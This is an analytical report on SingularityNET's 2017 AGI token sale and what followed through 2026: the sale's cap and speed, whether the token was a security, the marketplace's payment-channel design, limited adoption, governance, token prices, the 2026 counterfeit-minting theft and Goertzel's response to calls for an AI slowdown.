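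The limit of five ether, about $4,000, did some good. It allowed an ordinary person to make a serious purchase, and without it the fastest and richest buyers could have taken the whole public sale. The project could have kept the limit for longer but chose to drop it after a day. *SingularityNet ICO Review* said that most small investors had missed out because of big early buyers, and counted this as an opportunity because scarcity should push up the price. Most small investors could have missed out even if thousands of supporters were satisfied, as the email said, because at least three quarters of the people who registered got nothing.

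In the press release, Giacomelli defended the cap as a responsible decision not to take more money than the project needed. With $361 million in pledges, the founders could probably have raised more, and several projects with less to show raised far more that year. But a low cap also suited buyers who hoped to resell. The review listed the "small hard cap" among its reasons to expect a big gain once the token began trading on exchanges.

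After the sale, the project told supporters that it had begun cybersecurity audits of the results and would finish them in early January. Crowdfund Insider called the work a compliance audit.

### Was it the fastest sale?

Crowdfund Insider asked in its headline whether the sale had set a record, and wrote that it was probably one of the fastest ever. It mentioned that Gifto, another token project, had recently sold out in a minute but raised slightly less money. SingularityNET's press release did not claim a record.

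Crowdfund Insider had reported on a better comparison in June 2017. Brave, a web browser company, had raised over $36 million in about 30 seconds by selling its Basic Attention Token. Fortune (2017) put the amount at $35 million in about the same time, and SiliconANGLE's *Brendan Eich's Brave web browser raises $35M in 'initial coin offering'* (2017) called the sale faster than any previous coin offering.

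The difference between $35 million and $36 million comes from converting ether to dollars. Brave's notice, Basic Attention Token's *BAT Sale Finishes Quickly* (2017), says the sale reached its cap of 156,250 ether but doesn't give a time. According to *$35 Million in 30 Seconds* (2017), one buyer spent 20,000 ether, worth about $4.7 million. That implies a price of about $235 per ether and a sale total of about $36.7 million.

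Brave had raised roughly the same amount in less than half the time, nearly seven months earlier, so SingularityNET would not hold the speed record even if its whole $36 million had arrived in the final 66 seconds. The sale was also not exceptionally large. Bancor, a project for exchanging tokens automatically, raised about $153 million in roughly three hours in June 2017.

Speed was a poor measure of merit because a project could sell out faster simply by setting a lower cap or price. Ethereum added a block about every 15 seconds, so a 66-second sale lasted four or five blocks, and the buyers who succeeded had their payments ready before it opened. SingularityNET has a better claim to credit for limiting how much each buyer could spend on the first day. Brave's sale had no equivalent, and its largest reported buyer spent 4,000 times SingularityNET's limit.

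### Was the token a security?

A security is an investment such as a share or bond. In the United States, anyone who sells one to the public must either register the offer with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and make extensive disclosures, or qualify for an exemption. Courts use the Howey test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case, to decide whether an unusual investment is a security. It qualifies if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

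*SingularityNET (AGI) ICO Analysis* applied the test and concluded that the token was unlikely to be a security, but gave no reasons. Goertzel told International Business Times that the AGI token was a "utility token", something people would buy to use the network.

The SEC had already warned that this might not be enough. In a July 2017 report on The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, it told the industry that tokens were securities whenever they met the ordinary legal requirements, as the law firm BCLP recounts in *SAFTs in Telegram's Wake*.

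The SEC's chairman, Jay Clayton, issued a stronger warning on 11 December, ten days before SingularityNET's sale. Posner (2017), in *SEC Chair Clayton issues statement on cryptocurrencies and ICOs*, quotes his view that the token sales he had seen promoted "[b]y and large" involved securities. Clayton also said he had asked the enforcement staff to police the area vigorously. Legal Examiner's *ICYMI* notes his point that the term "utility token" can elevate form over substance, and adds that he was speaking for himself, not the whole commission.

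Clayton did allow that some tokens might not be securities. Dechert's *SEC Chairman Issues Major Statement on Cryptocurrency and ICOs* (2017) lists two signs that a token is a security: the seller emphasises that it could rise in value, or encourages a secondary market where buyers can resell it.

In a statement that *SingularityNet ICO Review* reproduces, the SingularityNET team said it had made no formal arrangements with exchanges and would not support or facilitate secondary trading. But it added that major exchanges had been in touch and that some would list the token anyway. This implied that buyers would be able to resell the token, and the review recommended it as "a very good flipping opportunity".

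The project has a weaker defense under the rest of the Howey test. Buyers paid in ether, the foundation pooled the money, and the value of the tokens depended on whether Goertzel's team built a network that people wanted to use. VentureBeat reported that a public beta accepting the tokens was due at the time of the sale, but International Business Times gave 2018 as the date of the public launch. Most buyers in December 2017 could not have had much immediate need for AI services from a marketplace at that stage. The best counterargument is that the token had a real function in the design and gave no claim on profits. That makes it different from a share, but the Howey test does not require an investment to resemble one.

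On balance, the analysts were too confident in writing "unlikely", though this may be excusable because they wrote before the sale had a date and therefore before Clayton's statement. By 2019 Wilson Sonsini was advising that US law treated most tokens as securities and that issuers most often relied on exemptions for private offerings to accredited investors.

US law applied to tokens the foundation sold to people in the United States, wherever the foundation was based. International Business Times reported that the team was creating it in Switzerland, and FinSMEs also described SingularityNET as Swiss. These reports are hard to reconcile with the later announcement of a move from Amsterdam to Zug.

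The project told supporters that it had approached some of the world's most important regulators before the sale, explained its technology and followed their suggestions. It did not name the regulators or say what they had suggested. The apparent restriction on American buyers suggests that the project's lawyers took seriously the risk that the token was a security, despite what the team said about its utility. If it was a security, the project's legal position in the United States depended largely on that restriction and on how well the identity checks enforced it.

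## What was delivered after the sale, 2018 to 2026

Before the sale, the founders told Bitcoin Magazine that the platform would be "fully deployed in 2018". They promised a full system by the third quarter and a few hundred AI algorithms on the market by the end of the year.

### The marketplace opens

By the end of 2018 the team had only reached an alpha version, which ran on Kovan, a test copy of Ethereum where tokens have no value. The public launch came in early 2019, and The Cryptonomist described its three steps. Volunteers first tried the marketplace on Ropsten, another test network. The team then opened the test to everybody on 11 February and planned the official launch for the end of the month.

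The marketplace opened in beta about five months after the promised quarter, a modest delay for software of this kind. The promise of hundreds of algorithms on the market in 2018 failed completely, because the marketplace did not open that year.

According to The Sociable's *SingularityNET launches decentralized AI marketplace*, the product was a kind of app store for companies and developers who needed AI in their own systems, and customers could pay in AGI tokens. Goertzel claimed it was the first AI marketplace that individuals could reasonably use. He thought decentralised control was not yet crucial but expected it to become so as AI grew more powerful. Launch publicity in FF News mentioned more than twenty partnerships, including with UNESCO and the government of Malta, though announcing a partnership takes much less commitment than buying a service.

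A second beta followed in September 2019. It added free trials and kits for calling the services from two common programming languages. One popular service wrote tweets in the style of Donald Trump. The Bitcoin Street Journal reported that the team also planned to accept PayPal. Customers would no longer have had to buy a digital coin before trying a service, but they would also have lost their main reason to own one.

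### What Whitepaper 2.0 changed

The original design put every job on Ethereum. Each caption took two transactions, one to lock up the money and one to release it, so a hundred captions would need 200 transactions, each with its own fee and delay. A robot that needed to recognise a face during a conversation could not work this way.

Whitepaper 2.0, of February 2019, dealt with this by keeping most payments off the blockchain. Its main tool was the payment channel, a running tab backed by a deposit. CSIRO's *Payment Channel (aka., State Channel)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, explains the general method. Two parties exchange signed, numbered records of small payments directly, and a smart contract settles the final balance.

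In SingularityNET's version, the customer puts, say, 300 tokens into an escrow contract and opens a channel to the vision agent. With the first request, the customer signs a message authorising the agent to collect 3 tokens. The second message authorises a total of 6, the third 9, and so on. None of these messages goes to Ethereum. After a hundred captions, the agent submits only the latest message and collects all 300 tokens, so two or three transactions replace 200. If the agent disappears early, the customer can recover the unspent deposit once the channel's time limit passes.

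The second new part was the daemon, a helper program that a developer runs on the same server as the AI. SingularityNET's *snet-daemon* (2018) describes it as an adapter for services that weren't built to work with the network. The daemon receives each request, checks the payment message and passes the request on. When the developer wants to collect the money, the daemon finds the latest total, raises a counter so that old messages can't be reused, and sends the claim to Ethereum. Without the daemon, every developer would have had to learn blockchain programming before selling an AI service.

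Customers could search the registry of services by organisation, service name or subject tag. According to Built on Cardano, searching Ethereum was slow and expensive, so the marketplace used a centralised copy of the registry. Marketplace customers saw only services that had passed an approval step. SingularityNET describes the marketplace's contents as a "curated set of Services" in its description of the marketplace software.

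These were sensible engineering choices, but they weakened two ideas from 2017. The daemon checks payment before the AI does the work, so the customer bears the risk of a bad answer, though only for the price of one request. Ethereum now records the total a buyer has paid a seller but not the individual jobs, which makes it harder for outsiders to check a seller's ratings against real purchases.

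### How much people used it

None of the accounts of the marketplace gives its revenue or its number of paying customers. The best outside assessment is *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (2025) by Mafrur, a finance researcher at Macquarie University in Australia. Mafrur writes that SingularityNET and the data marketplace Ocean Protocol had made significant progress on infrastructure but that "the overall traction remains limited". Usage was modest, and many of the services were not very different from what people could get through ordinary web services or free collections of models. Elsewhere the paper calls SingularityNET's adoption "gradual yet steadily expanding", but it gives no numbers for either statement.

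SingularityNET publishes the address of its escrow contract, and Ethereum permanently records every deposit and claim. Anyone could add up the claims to find how many tokens sellers had collected, although the total would include any purchases by SingularityNET's own staff.

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded an update to the daemon as recently as 1 March 2026. It also listed 52 stars, which programmers use to bookmark projects they like or want to follow. That is very few for a program that every seller on a thriving market would have to run, although developers can use the daemon without starring it.

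Demand was weak because the market had to attract buyers and sellers at the same time, and both had to manage digital wallets. The founders' own agents could serve as the first sellers, but they could not supply the first customers. Mafrur adds that the big cloud companies offered free tiers and business support, and that researchers often gave away leading models.

### Sophia

Hanson's robot was supposed to carry its own node of the network and draw its intelligence from it. Whitepaper 2.0 (SingularityNET, 2019) listed many robot services under development, including a dialogue engine based on OpenCog, face recognition, gaze tracking and a laughter detector. These would have been real components of the robot's mind, but they were still unfinished more than a year after the sale.

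The plan for 2019 was to give Sophia "a genuine model of mind for the first time", meaning a working representation of what the person in front of the robot thinks, feels and wants. The team needed this for Loving AI, a project to have the robot express unconditional love. The team said this first model would not match a typical human's understanding of other minds.

There is no good evidence that Sophia's mind ever ran on the marketplace as the campaign had suggested, with the robot buying its abilities from independent developers. SingularityNET's staff did write software for Sophia, but Goertzel's team had been doing that before the network existed.

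### Votes and benefit tasks

Token holders did get votes. In April 2024, for example, they approved merging their token with two others. But Built on Cardano explains that any change the voters choose also needs the SingularityNET Foundation's approval. Mafrur also describes a mix of token voting and oversight by the foundation, which leads the strategy.

The foundation's veto was defensible in 2019, when the network was small, but by 2026 it had lasted far longer than a start-up phase. Members could advise the foundation and sometimes decide with it, well short of the full democracy in the plan.

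Benefit tasks fared worse. *Built on Cardano* still describes them as a future feature, and no figures are known for subsidised tasks or payments. The closest existing programme is Deep Funding, through which the community awards grants to developers. It pays people to build projects, some of them useful to society, whereas benefit tasks were meant to subsidise finished work for clinics or schools that could not afford it. A grant programme is much easier to run, because voters can read a proposal but would struggle to check thousands of small jobs.

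### The buyers and the $36 million

People who bought the AGI token to resell it did very well if they sold quickly. Exchanges began trading it in January 2018. The price of the first trades is uncertain, but by the end of the month the token had reached about $1.80, some 25 times the average sale price of 7.2 cents. The whole cryptocurrency market then collapsed, and in March 2020 the token fell below one cent, roughly 90% under the sale price.

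Neither movement had much to do with AI services, since the peak came a year before the marketplace opened. A later recovery also had little to do with them. OpenAI, one of the centralised companies SingularityNET was meant to challenge, released ChatGPT in November 2022. Research that Mafrur cites found that AI-themed coins gained as much as 41% more than expected within two weeks. SingularityNET's coin then rose more than tenfold in early 2023.

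No known account traces the $36 million from the sale through to spending, or compares the spending with the 2017 budget for business development, infrastructure and AI. Goertzel had told Bitcoin Magazine that "a war chest" would help the project take on Google and Facebook. SingularityNET did announce a public session on its finances in mid-2022, with Goertzel and the chief operating officer, Janet Adams, answering questions.

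How much the foundation had to spend depended heavily on how long it kept the ether that buyers had paid. At $800 each, $36 million was 45,000 ether, which would have been worth nearly $60 million in mid-January 2018 and less than $4.5 million in mid-December of that year. The foundation probably sold at least some of it early to pay salaries, but the timing of those sales could easily have affected its finances more than any item in the budget.

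In 2021 the foundation replaced the AGI token with AGIX. Holders received one AGIX for each AGI, and the maximum supply rose from one billion to two billion. The additional tokens could fund further development, but issuing them would reduce each existing holder's share of the total.

In 2024, SingularityNET joined the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with Ocean Protocol and Fetch.ai, which builds software agents that trade on their owners' behalf. From July that year, holders could exchange each AGIX for about 0.433 of Fetch.ai's token, FET, which the partners intended to rename ASI. Cudos, a smaller company that rents out computing power, joined the alliance later.

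The merger is incomplete. Ocean Protocol's foundation withdrew in October 2025, and in September 2026 the merged coin still traded as FET and AGIX still existed. *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* (Toon, 2026) reported that a thief who had obtained signing keys attacked three projects connected to the alliance that month. At SingularityNET, the thief created 900 million counterfeit AGIX, almost as many tokens as the project had created in 2017. The security firm PeckShield had put the number at 260 million in an earlier alert.

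The thief made about $2.25 million, mostly from genuine FET, because there were too few buyers for the counterfeits. Toon also reported a warning from Bitquery, a blockchain analysis firm, that most of the signing keys had still not been changed. The episode was damaging for a project meant to have no single point of control, because whoever held a few keys could override the limit on the supply.

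In its alert, PeckShield also valued 198.3 million AGIX at $14.42 million, or 7.3 cents each, almost exactly the average price in the 2017 sale. Before the counterfeits drove the price down, a buyer who had spent 5 ether, then worth about $4,000, and never sold would have held tokens worth roughly $4,000, while 5 ether kept since the sale would have been worth nearly $13,000.

### Are AI tokens decentralised?

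Other AI token projects also fell short. Mafrur compared the designs of ten AI tokens, looking at where the AI runs, what the token is for, how the blockchain reaches agreement and how the project expects to earn money. In nine of the ten, the AI runs wholly or mainly on ordinary computers outside the blockchain. The exception, Cortex, runs AI models inside smart contracts, but few people use it.

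The customer therefore must trust that the seller ran the promised model, much as with a conventional cloud service. Mafrur concludes that many projects have copied centralised AI services and added a token for payments and voting, and that some risk being used mainly for speculation.

Mafrur's method can only partly answer the question in the paper's subtitle, whether decentralised AI is an illusion. Mafrur did not measure how many people own most of each token, who wins the votes or how many independent sellers there are. A market in which a thousand developers ran AI on their own servers would be decentralised even if none of the computing took place on the blockchain.

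The projects' best reply is that decentralisation concerns who may sell, who gets paid and whether anybody can shut a seller out, and that running large models on a blockchain would be absurdly expensive. Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually provide better checks. They let a seller prove mathematically that a certain model produced an answer, without revealing the model, though Mafrur notes that this works only for small models so far.

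The reply is sound in general but less convincing for SingularityNET. Its registry and escrow are public contracts, so a developer could in principle find customers without the foundation's website. But most customers would look for services on that website, where someone has already decided which ones to show.

### AGI and Goertzel's view in 2026

SingularityNET has not produced AGI, and no published result shows that trade between its agents made them more generally intelligent. Its researchers continued with the other half of the plan, rebuilding OpenCog as a new system called Hyperon, and in 2022 were writing about general-purpose agents for the computer game Minecraft. Eight years after the sale, the team was again building infrastructure for agents to meet on. In November 2025, SingularityNET and its allies released ASI:Chain, a new blockchain meant to support billions of AI agents.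 *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that it was still in its development stage.

The strongest public AI models of late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The founders rightly feared this concentration, although Anthropic did not exist when they wrote their whitepaper, but they were wrong about how to remedy it. Goertzel's 2017 forecast of AGI within five to ten years runs until the end of 2027 and looks much more plausible than it did at the time, but the companies closest to AGI are the ones he wanted to outdo.

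In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow the improvement of their models. Goertzel replied two days later in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026). He agreed that the risks were real and that the industry was not taking adequate care. He rejected the view that building a superhuman AI would kill everyone, and thought the companies' sincere worry was "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest" and with elitism.

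Goertzel's main argument was that evil happens to people, companies and nations when they lose their balance, and is not a property of certain bad actors. He held that a mind must protect its identity and also grow beyond it, and that too much of either does harm. He wrote that he had seen grandiosity in himself more than once. He concluded that getting AGI "into the right hands" is the wrong way to frame the problem, because no group is immune to losing its balance.

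This is a better argument for shared control than the one in the whitepaper, since it doesn't depend on believing that the founders of a decentralised network are wiser than the heads of large companies. But it is awkward for the marketplace, because Goertzel says that struggle with others over limited resources is what usually pushes a mind out of balance, and SingularityNET's agents were supposed to develop by competing for paid work.
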